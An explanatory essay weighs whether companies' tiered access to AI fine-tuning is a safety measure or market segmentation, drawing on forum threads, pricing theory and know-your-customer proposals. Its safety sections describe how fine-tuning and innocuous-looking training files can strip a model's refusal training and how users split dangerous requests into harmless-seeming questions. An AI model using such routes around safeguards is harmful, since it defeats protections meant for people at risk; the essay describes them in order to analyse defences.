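# Tiered access to model fine-tuning: safety measure or market segmentation

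## What fine-tuning access is and how companies restrict it

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a customer's own data to change how the model behaves. A hospital might want a model that reads patient histories according to the hospital's diagnostic guidelines, and a law firm might want one that finds the relevant passages of case law. Neither is likely to train a large language model from scratch, but a modest set of good examples can substantially change how an existing one behaves. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports that by January 2024 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered customers a way to fine-tune models or had announced one.

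Companies offer fine-tuning access on different terms to different customers. Especially for their stronger models, they have often limited it to customers who had spent enough, verified their identity or could request it through an account manager. They often describe these restrictions as a matter of trust or safety, but critics say the tiers mostly follow spending, enterprise contracts and sales strategy.

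### What the customer supplies and what the company keeps

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning adjusts them again. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads example prompts and the answers it wants, and the company trains the model to give similar answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), the customer uploads prompts without answers, along with a grader (a program or second model that scores the first model's responses). The company then trains the model to score higher.

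OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* uses the example of a fictional company that has to answer security questionnaires. For a prompt such as "Do you have a dedicated security team?", the company wants a label (yes, no or needs review) and a short explanation drawn from its internal policy. Half of the score comes from an exact match on the label, and half from a second model that compares the explanation with a reference answer. The platform samples several answers to each prompt, scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, then repeats this across the dataset until the training run ends or the customer stops it. OpenAI recommends starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples and caps the training file at 50,000. In *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who tried the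 service, put the price at $100 per hour of training, plus the cost of any model that does the grading.

Fine-tuning happens on the company's machines. The customer receives an identifier for the new model and sends prompts to it over the API, the interface through which one program calls another. The customer changes the model, as Stanford HAI put it, "without ever directly accessing the model parameters". Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, hosts the fine-tuned models itself and promises that they are "available exclusively for your use". OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) went further, stating that such models "remain entirely under your control". The customer does decide what to use the model for, but OpenAI decides how long it runs, because it shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model they are based on. Under OpenAI's published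 schedule, every fine-tuned GPT-4.1 stops working on 14 January 2027.

Thinking Machines, an AI start-up, runs a service called Tinker that fine-tunes open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. Customers can download the trained weights and run them elsewhere. A vendor like this has little control over who fine-tunes a model, since a customer it turned away could take the same base model to a competitor or train it on rented hardware. Restrictions on fine-tuning are effective when a company keeps its models' weights private.

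The strictest way to restrict fine-tuning is not to offer it for a model at all. According to the Future of Life Institute, in November 2025 Anthropic offered fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, and OpenAI offered it for the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini but not for GPT-5. Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model in the comparison. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai had published the weights of their models in the comparison.

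The safety reason for restricting access is that fine-tuning can weaken a model's training to refuse harmful requests, sometimes without the customer intending it.

### Five kinds of gate

A gate is any condition that a customer must meet before a company lets it fine-tune a given model. Access without an application or a salesperson, open to any customer through the ordinary website or API, is self-serve. Five kinds of gate recur in the record:

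1. Payment history. The customer must have paid a set amount, usually over a minimum time. In July 2024, according to the forum notice *Customize GPT-4o Mini with Fine-Tuning* (2024), OpenAI opened fine-tuning of that small model to its two highest usage tiers only.
2. Identity check. Someone at the customer must prove who they are, usually with a government document. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates* opened RFT of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, to "verified organizations".
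3. Application stating a purpose. The customer describes what it wants to build and the company picks. Nebius' *Reinforcement fine-tuning research program*, from a cloud provider, invited applications from firms in fields such as law and finance with "objectively verifiable tasks".
4. Invitation through an account team. The company's own sales or account staff decide whom to enrol. In Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* the entry for GPT-5 reads "available by invitation only".
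5. High entry price. Anyone may ask, but the minimum bill is large. Amazon charges $100,000 a year for Nova Forge, a service for building custom versions of its Nova models, as SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025) reported.

These gates give a company very different information about the customer. A usage tier is an account level based on how much the customer has paid in total and how long ago they first paid. When GPT-4o mini fine-tuning opened, tier 4 required at least $250 in payments and 14 days since the first one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI slashes fine-tuning costs for GPT-4o mini with special limited-time offer* (2024). A year later, Greenblatt noted that $1,000 of spending was enough for tier 5, the top level. According to OpenAI's reference page *GPT-4o mini*, the tiers exist to set rate limits, which cap how much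 traffic each customer may send, and an account moves up automatically as it spends more, so nobody at the company has to look at the customer. When OpenAI put fine-tuning behind a tier, it reused a system built to ration traffic.

An identity check tells the company who a customer is, but not what they plan to do with the model. Greenblatt had to upload pictures of an identity document and of a face, and OpenAI accepted them immediately. The check costs the customer nothing, so it doesn't separate customers by their ability to pay, but it does turn some people away. In a comment on OpenAI's announcement, one developer wished for access without government ID because "the risk is a smidge too high". In another thread, *Is RFT actually available to the public?*, a user complained of "gatekeeping behind the ID verification".

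An application tells the company what the applicant plans to do, but the company may ask about plans that have little to do with harm. Nebius and OpenAI both focused on technical fit when describing the participants they wanted. Nebius had few places and wanted participants who would give feedback on an unfinished product. OpenAI's *Custom Models* programme, in which "selected organizations" worked with OpenAI researchers on their own version of GPT-4, was aimed at holders of private datasets of at least billions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

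An invitation through an account team is the hardest of the five to judge from outside, because only the staff who apply the criterion know what it is. Account-managed customers, meaning those with an assigned account team, usually have one because of the size of their business, so this route favours large buyers even if the criterion does not. Microsoft also restricts access by model rather than by technique. Its list of models for RFT includes o4-mini with no such condition, but GPT-5 has had one even in general release, which Microsoft described in May 2026 as "gated GA" (general availability).

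Of the five restrictions, only a high price brings in revenue directly. It also tends to come with a better product. Nova Forge customers start from a checkpoint, a saved stage of Amazon's own training, and mix their data with datasets Amazon has curated, according to TechRadar's *AWS Nova Forge could be your company's cue* (2025). AWS, Amazon's cloud arm, also lists early use of new Nova models among the benefits. Customers need approval as well as a subscription. According to AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*, they must wait for an email confirming that the Nova team has approved their request. Ordinary Nova features need no Forge subscription.

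Companies sometimes call the customers who get access first "trusted". A trusted-customer tier gives some customers fine-tuning rights that others lack, on the ground that they can be relied on. OpenAI tested GPT-4o fine-tuning with "a handful of trusted partners" before opening it to all paying developers in August 2024. In the announcement, OpenAI named two of them: Cosine, which makes a software engineering assistant, and Distyl, which works for Fortune 500 companies. It reported their benchmark scores but did not explain why it trusted them.

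A company can also withdraw access it used to offer, as OpenAI is now doing. Since 7 May 2026, OpenAI has refused new self-serve training jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it limited new jobs to organisations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and these remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027.

### Checks that come after admission

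Companies restrict who may fine-tune their models and separately control what approved customers do. People arguing about tiered access make mistakes when they confuse the two.

OpenAI follows the usual order. It screens the training data automatically, and a job cannot proceed until its file passes. When training ends, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories of harm, including harassment, self-harm and advice on illicit acts, each with its own threshold. If too many answers fail in any category, the company blocks the model from use and tells the customer which category was responsible. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar procedure, in which the company evaluates the data, simulates conversations with the trained model, and applies thresholds that customers cannot change. Both companies monitor models in use for breaches of their rules, and Microsoft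 also adds guardrails that block or flag harmful prompts and answers.

These checks examine content, and by default they apply equally to a two-person start-up and a bank. The safety value of a gate on customers is whatever it adds to these checks. The checks do not catch every dangerous model, and Stanford HAI concluded in early 2024 that no available mitigation could guarantee against harmful customisation. A gate could therefore add some safety, but this does not show that a rule about spending or contracts does so.

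Having an account team can affect both whether a customer gets access and how closely people review what it does afterwards. Microsoft lets managed customers apply to modify its abuse monitoring. If Microsoft approves, it stops storing samples of their traffic for human reviewers, though automated review may continue. These customers may have good reasons to apply, such as confidential records.

### What the dispute is about

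Companies' motives for tiering access are hard to observe, and knowing them would not settle much, because one restriction can lower misuse risk, raise revenue and cut costs at the same time. A $100,000 fee brings in money, keeps out nearly everyone acting alone, malicious or not, and spares the company from supporting many small customers. A company might set such a fee purely for profit and unintentionally reduce misuse, and another might adopt an identity check out of sincere concern about misuse and find that it stops nobody dangerous.

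Evidence can more easily show which facts about a customer decide admission, what would have to change before the company changed its admission rule, and what effect the rule has compared with admitting everyone under the same later checks. Misuse risk here means the chance that a customer will use the model to cause harm, multiplied by the size of that harm, so a rule can reduce it by excluding likely offenders or those who could do the most damage.

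Tiered access can be described as safety gating or as price discrimination. Safety gating means setting admission rules to lower misuse risk. Price discrimination means charging customers differently, or offering them different versions, based on what they will pay rather than what they cost to serve. If a large customer with one well-prepared project takes less staff time than fifty small customers, a company may favour it to save money, so a tier that tracks spending does not by itself prove price discrimination.

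The first of three explanations for these restrictions is market segmentation. On this view, companies sort customers by what they will pay, and they offer fine-tuning of their best models as a premium feature to draw buyers into larger contracts. Their talk of trust would then be a way to make an ordinary sales practice look respectable.

According to the safety explanation, a company should admit only customers it can identify and hold to account, because checks after training cannot catch every harmful model. The company can then use spending and contracts as rough evidence of who a customer is.

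The remaining explanation is cost, capacity and product fit. On this view, fine-tuning takes scarce hardware and staff time, so companies limit it to projects that justify the effort, or drop it. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* (2026), one developer guessed that OpenAI had given up on fine-tuning until new data centres provided spare computing power.

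## The case that the tiers are market segmentation

In 2024, developers on OpenAI's own forum accused the company of tiering access for commercial reasons. OpenAI was then letting only some organisations fine-tune GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in a programme that its *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning* describes as "experimental access". In the thread *Future of OpenAI API = Preferred accounts get access to new models*, the first poster used GPT-4o fine-tuning as an example. They complained that "those OpenAI prefers" got each new API product more than eight months before "regular individuals & startups", and asked the company to admit it if that was the policy. The eight months make sense only if counted from the GPT-4 programme, since the first GPT-4o dates from May 2024. A reply agreed and guessed at the threshold, saying that for a Fortune 500 firm "your $1 million budget might get you an account manager".

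Other forum members held milder versions of the same belief. In *Access to GPT-4 finetuning*, one member thought that being a "high-revenue generating Enterprise client" might help an applicant, but that the use case mattered more for ordinary developers. In *Any idea when gpt-4 fine tuning will be released for everyone?*, another expected that GPT-4 fine-tuning "will only be for businesses".

The forum members were guessing from outside OpenAI, and some of what they reported counts against their guesses. They said that OpenAI showed a "request access" button only to accounts that had fine-tuned a model before, and then asked for a form describing the intended application. One member who had used fine-tuned models for a while found GPT-4 available, while another who had started the day before did not. A history of fine-tuning jobs is a record of purchases, but it is cheap to build. One member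 advised someone who wanted access to fine-tune the older GPT-3.5 Turbo five to ten times over a few days.

Critics made the same argument in April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, although that dispute was over access to the model itself rather than to fine-tuning. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) gave the company's stated reason for the limits, which was that the model might power cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco were among the first organisations with access.

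David Aronchick, in *The Frontier Became a Club*, contrasted the announcement's language about trust and safety review with the list of companies, which also included Google, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase. In *The Gate and the Alembic*, a developer who builds on Claude granted that Mythos "sounds genuinely dangerous" but objected more bluntly that the organisations with access were "the ones that can afford enterprise contracts", while university researchers, independent auditors and open-source maintainers got nothing. The claim about open-source maintainers is overstated, because Aronchick's list included the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. It is also hard to infer much from the list, because the firms whose software most of the world runs are rich and also have the most flaws worth fixing first. A company thinking only about cyberattacks might have drawn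 up much the same list.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, took a more careful line in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* in June 2026. Thompson sympathised with the "cynics" who call Anthropic's warnings scare-mongering for marketing, but could also believe that the cautious release of Mythos was justified. Thompson predicted that Anthropic would restrict its API over time "in the name of safety" while gaining the closer hold on the end user that its business needs, but also thought that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety reasons. If so, the restrictions could serve Anthropic's commercial interests without anyone having lied about why they exist.

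### Why a seller withholds a better version

The economic theory behind the charge is much older than AI. Customers value the same product differently, so any single price is lower than some would have paid and too high for others, who go without. A seller would like to charge each customer the most that customer will pay. To come close, it needs some power over its price, so that rivals do not simply undercut it, customers who differ in what they will pay, and some obstacle to resale, so that those who buy at the low price cannot supply those who face the high one. A company that keeps its models' weights private meets the last condition fairly well, since customers never hold the fine-tuned model.

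If the seller can tell customer groups apart, it can charge them different prices, as a cinema does for students. If it can't, it can sell two or more versions and let customers sort themselves, a practice known as versioning. But customers with a lot to spend may settle for the cheap version. The seller can prevent this by lowering the price of the good version or by making the cheap version worse. So leaving a feature out of the cheap version can be profitable even when including it would cost nothing.

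On the segmentation view, ordinary access to a strong model is the cheap version, and fine-tuning is the feature the seller has left out.

### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a base model and the same model with fine-tuning, and serving customers costs it nothing. Ten enterprises each value the base model at $100,000 and the tuned one at $300,000. A hundred small firms each value the base model at $10,000 and the tuned one at $12,000.

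| What the company offers | Who buys | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model at 12 | All 110 customers | 1,320 |
| Tuned model at 300 | Ten enterprises | 3,000 |
| Base at 10, tuned at 210 | Small firms buy the base, enterprises the tuned | 3,100 |
| Tuned at 300 for enterprises and 12 for small firms | All 110 customers | 4,200 |

The last offer works only if the company can tell an enterprise from a small firm. Otherwise, every enterprise will claim to be small and pay 12, and the third offer is the best available.

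The company can charge an enterprise at most 210 for the tuned model, because the enterprise could buy the base model instead. An enterprise that bought the base model for 10 would be 90 better off, since the base model is worth 100 to it. The tuned model is worth 300 to it, so a price above 210 would leave it less than 90 better off. Selling the base model to small firms brings in 1,000, but it forces the company to give each of the ten enterprises a discount of 90, or 900 in all. With fewer than 90 small firms, the company would earn more by selling only to enterprises.

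The same arithmetic shows why small firms don't get fine-tuning. It is worth an extra 2 to each of them, so including it would raise 200 from the hundred. But enterprises could then buy the tuned model at 12 instead of 210, and the company would lose 198 on each, or 1,980. In general, let v(L) be what a feature is worth to a low-value customer, v(H) what it is worth to a high-value one, and n(L) and n(H) the number of each. The company gains by giving the feature to low-value customers only if

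v(L) − [n(H) / n(L)] × [v(H) − v(L)]

is above zero. For the base model this is 10 − 0.1 × 90, or 1. For fine-tuning it is 2 − 0.1 × 198, or −17.8. Nothing in the calculation refers to misuse. The small firms lose fine-tuning because of what enterprises would do if they had it.

### A model of how to price language models

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin proved a general form of this result in *The Economics of Large Language Models* (2025). With two types of customer, either the seller can take the whole value from both, or it serves the high type fully and cuts back what it sells to the low type according to the formula above. They then extended the analysis to many types of customer, building on earlier work on pricing by quality, notably Mussa and Rosen (1978).

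In their model a single seller faces buyers who each have many tasks. A buyer can spend input tokens (x) and output tokens (y) on a task and can also buy fine-tuning tokens (z), which improve the model on all its tasks at once. The precision of the result on a task is

x^α × y^β × (b + z)^γ

where b is the quality of the model before any fine-tuning, and α, β and γ set how much each ingredient matters. Each ingredient has diminishing returns, and each makes the others more useful. The seller pays a constant cost per token. It knows how buyers' valuations are spread across the market but cannot see the valuation of any one buyer.

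The model would be intractable if the seller had to consider every task of every buyer, but Bergemann and colleagues show that, with this formula, one number, θ, is enough to describe each buyer. This number combines how much accuracy is worth to the buyer on each task with how many tasks the buyer has. Two buyers with the same θ buy the same total number of tokens of each kind, however different their work is.

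In their main example, buyers' θ runs from 0 to 1, and the profit-maximising menu divides them into three bands. Those below 1/3 buy nothing, because every package on the menu costs more than it is worth to them. Those between 1/3 and 2/3 buy the model without fine-tuning, and only those above 2/3 fine-tune. A seller maximising total value would instead serve everyone and fine-tune for every buyer above 1/2. Given how the example distributes buyers, about one in nine gets fine-tuning, although it would be worth its cost for one in four. The seller withholds it from the rest for the same reason as in the worked example, to protect what it earns from buyers at the top.

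The seller can implement this menu by charging an entry fee and a price per token. A buyer at θ = 1/2 pays a small fee plus twice the seller's cost for each token. The buyer with the highest θ pays a fee more than eight times as large and gets tokens at cost. Amazon's pricing for Nova Forge, at $100,000 a year, is similar at least in having an entry fee.

The paper has since become *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), which Bergemann and colleagues revised in March 2026. In this version, the best contract is a committed spend, in which the buyer pays for a budget up front and then divides it among kinds of token, each priced at cost. They also add competition from open-source models. In slides for a talk in autumn 2025, they worked out a case with one leading company and rivals who sell a cheaper model at cost. Low-value buyers go to the rivals, and the highest-value buyers get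 the same package from the leader as they would from a monopolist. The leader offers buyers in between just enough that they don't also buy from a rival. That result assumes that fine-tuning doesn't improve the rivals' models, which is hard to reconcile with services such as Tinker that exist to fine-tune open-weight models. If rivals can fine-tune too, the leader presumably has less room to withhold fine-tuning.

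The model by Bergemann and colleagues includes no safety motive. The seller's payoff is what buyers pay minus the cost of the tokens, and no buyer can harm anybody. A company that had never thought about misuse would still offer tiers by customisation and usage, so the existence of tiers is weak evidence of concern about safety. It is also weak evidence of price discrimination, since the model shows what a profit-maximising monopolist would do and not what any company has done. Bergemann and colleagues also assume that the seller has enough computing power and that every buyer has suitable training data ready, though they acknowledge that the second assumption is often untrue.

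Some actual prices seem to fit the segmentation view. Bergemann and colleagues point to OpenAI's subscriptions, whose higher tiers give access to better models, more requests and custom versions. They also note that in January 2025 OpenAI charged more per token to run a fine-tuned model than to run the same model without fine-tuning, although fine-tuning does not make a model larger and so should not make each token more expensive to produce. The surcharge seems to be based on what fine-tuning is worth to customers. There may be other costs, such as keeping a rarely used model ready, but the surcharge is some of the better evidence for segmentation. Everyone faced this surcharge and could choose to pay it.

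Most API prices fit the segmentation case less well. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a plain-language account of the research from the Toulouse School of Economics, where Smolin works, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge developers a flat price per token, with no subscription fee or volume discount. In the theory, sellers price this way when they put growth ahead of short-term profit. The cost of GPT-4-class capability also fell by about 90% in the first 16 months after release. Both facts count against the idea that these companies were charging each kind of developer as much as they could. However, they cover only public prices. The terms of privately negotiated deals are secret, and a company that sorts its customers by willingness to pay would do most of the sorting in those deals.

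### High prices are easier to explain than refusals

Price discrimination explains high prices and missing features well, but it doesn't explain as well why a company would refuse a customer no matter what the customer offers.

In the worked example, the company earns most when it can tell its customers apart, and in that case it also sells the tuned model to small firms, at a price of 12. Account teams exist largely to know customers, so a company that only wanted to price discriminate would have them quote a price to anyone who asked. Even when the company can't tell customers apart, it offers the tuned model to everyone at 210, though small firms don't buy it.

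One forum thread doesn't fit the market segmentation explanation. In *Is there any way to get GPT-4o Fine-Tune Access?*, a developer had been on the waiting list since December. The developer's company had its own programmers, spent 10,000 a month on other tools and was willing to move entirely to a fine-tuned OpenAI model. OpenAI had not replied or named a price, though a company using tiers to increase revenue would have had good reason to do both.

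Those who see the tiers as market segmentation have some answers. Perhaps 10,000 a month was too little to interest a sales team, and ignoring the request was cheaper than haggling over it, although this relies partly on the cost explanation. A company might also avoid quoting low prices to small customers because large ones would hear of them and demand the same. An application form could also be the opening of a negotiation, but OpenAI's form asked about use cases, and forum members believed that a convincing project was what counted.

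The usage tiers fit this explanation poorly for a different reason. In July 2024, OpenAI required $250 of past payments for access to GPT-4o mini fine-tuning, which separated established accounts from new ones but hardly separated rich customers from poor ones. When it opened GPT-4o fine-tuning the following month, it gave every organisation a million free training tokens a day until 23 September, which is hard to square with charging a premium for access.

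Withholding a model also costs the seller money. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that AI companies earn their margins in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay cuts into the time they have to recover their spending. Ball was writing about limits that the US government might impose, but the same reasoning applies when a company limits its own releases. Anthropic later released a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, to the public in June, just over a week after it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). The timing doesn't prove a motive, but if commercial pressure had any effect here, it probably encouraged the company to open access.

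### Contracts and copying

Two versions of the accusation are less vulnerable to these difficulties, because in both the company wants something other than fine-tuning fees.

In the first, fine-tuning is a way to win larger contracts. Thompson argues that AI companies risk selling an interchangeable commodity and therefore want to own the point where users do their work, which makes it hard for customers to leave. Fine-tuning could bind customers in a similar way. A business that has spent months preparing examples and testing a tuned model can't take the result to another vendor. It then pays for every token it runs through that model, and OpenAI charges a higher rate for tuned models. On this view, a company might offer training for free, as OpenAI did for a few weeks in 2024, but still favor a bank with a million customers over a start-up with a good idea when staff time is short. Fine-tuning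 rights would fit naturally into the committed-spend contracts in the revised paper by Bergemann and colleagues, though their argument doesn't depend on including them.

In the second variant, the company withholds the tuned model to keep it from rivals. Distillation means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one, and Thompson writes that AI companies have lost tens of billions of dollars building models that others, mostly in China, then distil and give away. A rival that does this always does more damage than it pays for as a customer. Suppose that in the worked example the company can tell enterprises from small firms, but can't identify the one small firm that would use the tuned model to build a substitute and take all the small-firm business. Selling small firms the tuned model instead of the base model would earn an extra 200, but the substitute would cost the company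 at least the 1,000 that the base model brings in. So it withholds the tuned model from all hundred small firms, including the 99 that are harmless.

This explains why a company would refuse to sell access at any ordinary price. In both this argument and the safety argument, the company excludes many harmless customers because it cannot identify the dangerous one, and the two arguments differ only in who suffers the loss.

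Anthropic's conduct with Fable 5 shows how hard it can be to separate safety from market segmentation. Thompson reports that the company said at launch that it would covertly make the model less useful for developing frontier language models, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its stated reason was that it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. According to the same passage, using Claude to develop competing models already broke Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic soon dropped the secrecy and openly passed such requests to a weaker model. Whatever the motive, the restriction both protected the company's market position and served its declared safety aim.

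The copying argument is much stronger for keeping a model off the market than for restricting fine-tuning. Distillation needs only a model's answers, which anyone with ordinary API access can buy, so a company that sells its best model's answers to the public does little to stop copying by refusing to let most customers fine-tune it. The argument would explain the restriction only if a tuned model gave a rival something the ordinary one doesn't, and neither Thompson nor the critics of the Mythos release make that case.

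### What the segmentation view predicts

If companies restrict fine-tuning mainly in order to sort customers by what they will pay, several things should follow.

1. Money should open the gate. A customer that the company has turned away should get in by committing to spend enough, without providing any new information about its identity or plans.
2. The size of a customer's business should predict admission better than anything related to misuse. A small firm with a verified identity and a harmless project should stay outside while a large one with a vague project gets in.
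3. Customers should pay well above the extra cost of serving them for the restricted version, after allowing for computing power and staff time.
4. Gates should follow a model's commercial position. Companies should restrict fine-tuning of whichever model customers most want and relax the rule when a newer model takes its place, even if the older one is as easy to misuse as before.
5. Competition should loosen gates. If a rival offers comparable fine-tuning on a self-serve basis, the company should cut its price or open access, and the mid-sized customers who are most likely to leave should benefit first.
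6. Better information about customers should lead to more individual prices and fewer refusals.

The two variants make further predictions. If fine-tuning is meant to attract larger contracts, the company should include it cheaply or free with a big commitment, and account teams should offer it to customers who haven't asked. If the aim is to hinder copying, the company should refuse mainly AI developers and customers whose business it can't see, whatever they are willing to pay, while a bank or hospital of any size should have little trouble getting access.

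## The case that the tiers are a safety measure

The safety view explains refusals better than the segmentation view. Misuse mostly harms people who receive none of the customer's payment, so a company that cares about misuse may refuse some customers however much they offer.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, gives three arguments for releasing a model that malicious people would like to use. The model may refuse dangerous requests and resist attempts to get round its refusals, monitoring may catch misuse before it does severe harm, or the company may give access only to people who will not misuse the model. OpenAI calls the third "trust-based access", and its examples include identity checks, "trusted customer relationships" and fine-tuning rights that vary between customers.

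Fine-tuning weakens the case that refusals and monitoring keep a model safe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites evidence that training a model to refuse has a fairly shallow effect, much of it on the first few words of an answer. A customer can undo that effect by training the model again. Screening the customer's data is also harder than screening ordinary prompts, because there are many more ways to attack and even training files that look harmless can remove a model's safeguards. Testing the finished model helps, but the tests cover only what the testers thought to ask. If a company can't tell from a file whether the resulting model will be dangerous, it has to rely more on knowing who sent the file.

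### Vetting customers

The general idea is structured access. In Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022), the developer keeps the model and lets people use it at arm's length instead of publishing it, to allow safe uses while preventing dangerous ones. The developer has to limit what users do with the model and stop them from escaping those limits by modifying or copying it. Fine-tuning modifies a model, so on this view a company can't leave it unrestricted. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reserves the strictest controls for the most capable systems, including identity checks, logging and revocable access, so that someone is accountable for every use.

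Under Google DeepMind's proposal, the company would first decide which purposes justify access to a dual-use capability, meaning one that can be used for good or harm. Applicants would submit a statement of intended use, much as academics submit plans for dual-use experiments to a review body. The company would then monitor whether each account's traffic matched its statement and investigate any sudden rise in volume, change of ownership or connections from sanctioned countries.

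Google DeepMind suggests that a company might require customers who want fine-tuning to give their dataset to an internal team, which would run the training and test the model before returning it. This would prevent customers from adding dangerous abilities without oversight. It would also take staff time for every job, so the company would probably have to ration fine-tuning even if it trusted every customer.

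The company would vet customers as well as their plans, using an approach Google DeepMind borrows from banking. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules in the United States require banks to form a "reasonable belief" about who each customer is and to check for known or suspected terrorists. Banks investigate riskier customers further, for instance by finding out who ultimately owns a company. Google DeepMind suggests that AI developers could do the same, and could also review an applicant's past queries for a record of safe use.

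People have also got round such rules in banking. When banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split their payments over several days or accounts, and lawmakers made the splitting itself a crime. Users of AI models can split requests similarly. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants to modify a virus to evade the immune system. A model would refuse that request, but it might answer a series of ordinary questions that add up to it, such as which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A virologist might ask the same question for good reasons, so the model can't tell from the wording whether it should answer.

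Wybitul proposes that experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and that the company require credentials according to category. In biology, basic knowledge would be open to all, gene-editing protocols would require an identity check, and information about viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only about 0.85% of queries. OpenAI gave a similar reason for Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted security workers more permissive models. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in some code may come from someone fixing it or from someone planning an attack.

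Wybitul and OpenAI were writing about the answers a model gives, but their approach also matters for fine-tuning. Google DeepMind describes offering everyone a version of a model without a dangerous capability, and offering a version with it to users who have passed a review. If developers could remove a capability so thoroughly that restoring it took as much work as creating it, they could let anyone fine-tune the reduced version without risk from that capability, and vet customers only for the full version. Current methods fall well short of this, and researchers dispute whether they remove knowledge or only hide it. Until the methods improve, the safety argument for vetting customers who fine-tune applies even to those whose own projects are harmless.

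### How a gate can reduce harm

A simple formula shows what a gate would have to do:

expected harm = N × m × h × u

Here N is the number of customers the company admits, m is the share of them who are malicious, h is the harm from each successful case of misuse, and u is the chance that nobody stops it. Proponents describe several mechanisms that each lower at least one of these factors.

Customers who have shown a passport can expect that the company could trace a dangerous model back to them, which should lower m. Identity checks also lower N × m over time, because a banned user cannot simply open another anonymous account. OpenAI lists traceability and keeping out banned users as reasons for checking identity. Wybitul puts the cost of a commercial check at under $2 per user. A check identifies whoever opened the account, but someone else may be using it. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires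 hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that from 1 September 2026 individual members of OpenAI's cyber programme must log in with a hardware-backed passkey or return to ordinary access.

A contract gives the company legal recourse. Applicants to the programme tell OpenAI who they are, their relationship with the company and how they plan to use the models, and accept legal terms. A false statement on the form is probably easier to prove than an intention to cause harm. Suing someone doesn't undo what they did, so contracts work mainly by discouraging misuse, which lowers m. They should work best on customers with assets, in countries where the company can enforce a judgment. This gives a company a legitimate reason to treat an established business differently from an individual.

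A customer with a valuable account also has something to lose. Suppose misuse would gain a customer G, the company would catch it with probability p, and losing the account would cost the customer V. Misuse is worthwhile only if G is greater than p × V, so a higher V lowers m. A start-up whose product runs on its fine-tuned model has a high V, because the company holds the weights and can switch the model off. Egan and Heim (2023) make the same point about computing power in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, noting that a cloud provider can suspend remote access at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists the ability to revoke access from users who try to get round safeguards as one of the reasons for KYC. The threat of losing the account has less effect on a dishonest employee or a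 thief using a bank's account, since the bank bears most of the loss.

A smaller group of customers lowers N, and it also lowers u if reviewers watch each customer more closely. OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it might limit the use of its more permissive models where it stores no customer data, or where customers come through another company's platform and OpenAI sees less of what they do. Microsoft, by contrast, lets account-managed customers apply for less monitoring. This raises u for customers the company has chosen to trust, so a safety argument for the gate would have to show that their lower m makes up for it.

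Finally, opening access in stages limits harm while the checks are new. The company keeps N small until it has a better estimate of u, and it can also lower h by releasing a weaker version first, as Google DeepMind suggests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a similar idea among its examples of safety measures. According to *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a company could start with registered API users and open access further after successful monitoring.

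However, a small early group is a poor test of whether the checks stop attackers. If one customer in 5,000 is malicious, a random group of 500 has about a 90% chance of containing no malicious customers, and a group chosen for its trustworthiness should be even less likely to contain any. Early customers can reveal false alarms and technical faults, but to learn what the checks miss, the company needs testers who try to beat them.

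### How many harmless customers a gate turns away

Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose 50,000 customers want to fine-tune a model and ten of them are malicious. Ordinary checks miss one malicious customer in five, and each one they miss does $5 million of harm. An identity check drives away half of the malicious customers and 5% of the harmless ones. Alternatively, the company could pick 500 customers by lottery and watch them so closely that it misses only one malicious customer in twenty.

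| Policy | Malicious customers admitted | Expected harm | Harmless customers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 10 | $10 million | 0 |
| Identity check | 5 | $5 million | About 2,500 |
| Lottery for 500 places | 0.1 on average | $25,000 | About 49,500 |

The lottery cuts expected harm by a factor of 400 without anyone learning anything about the customers. A factor of 100 comes from admitting fewer people, and a factor of four comes from monitoring them better. Any gate that keeps the group small will therefore look very protective, including one that admits the biggest spenders. So a company can truthfully say that its gate reduces misuse even if the gate doesn't favor trustworthy customers.

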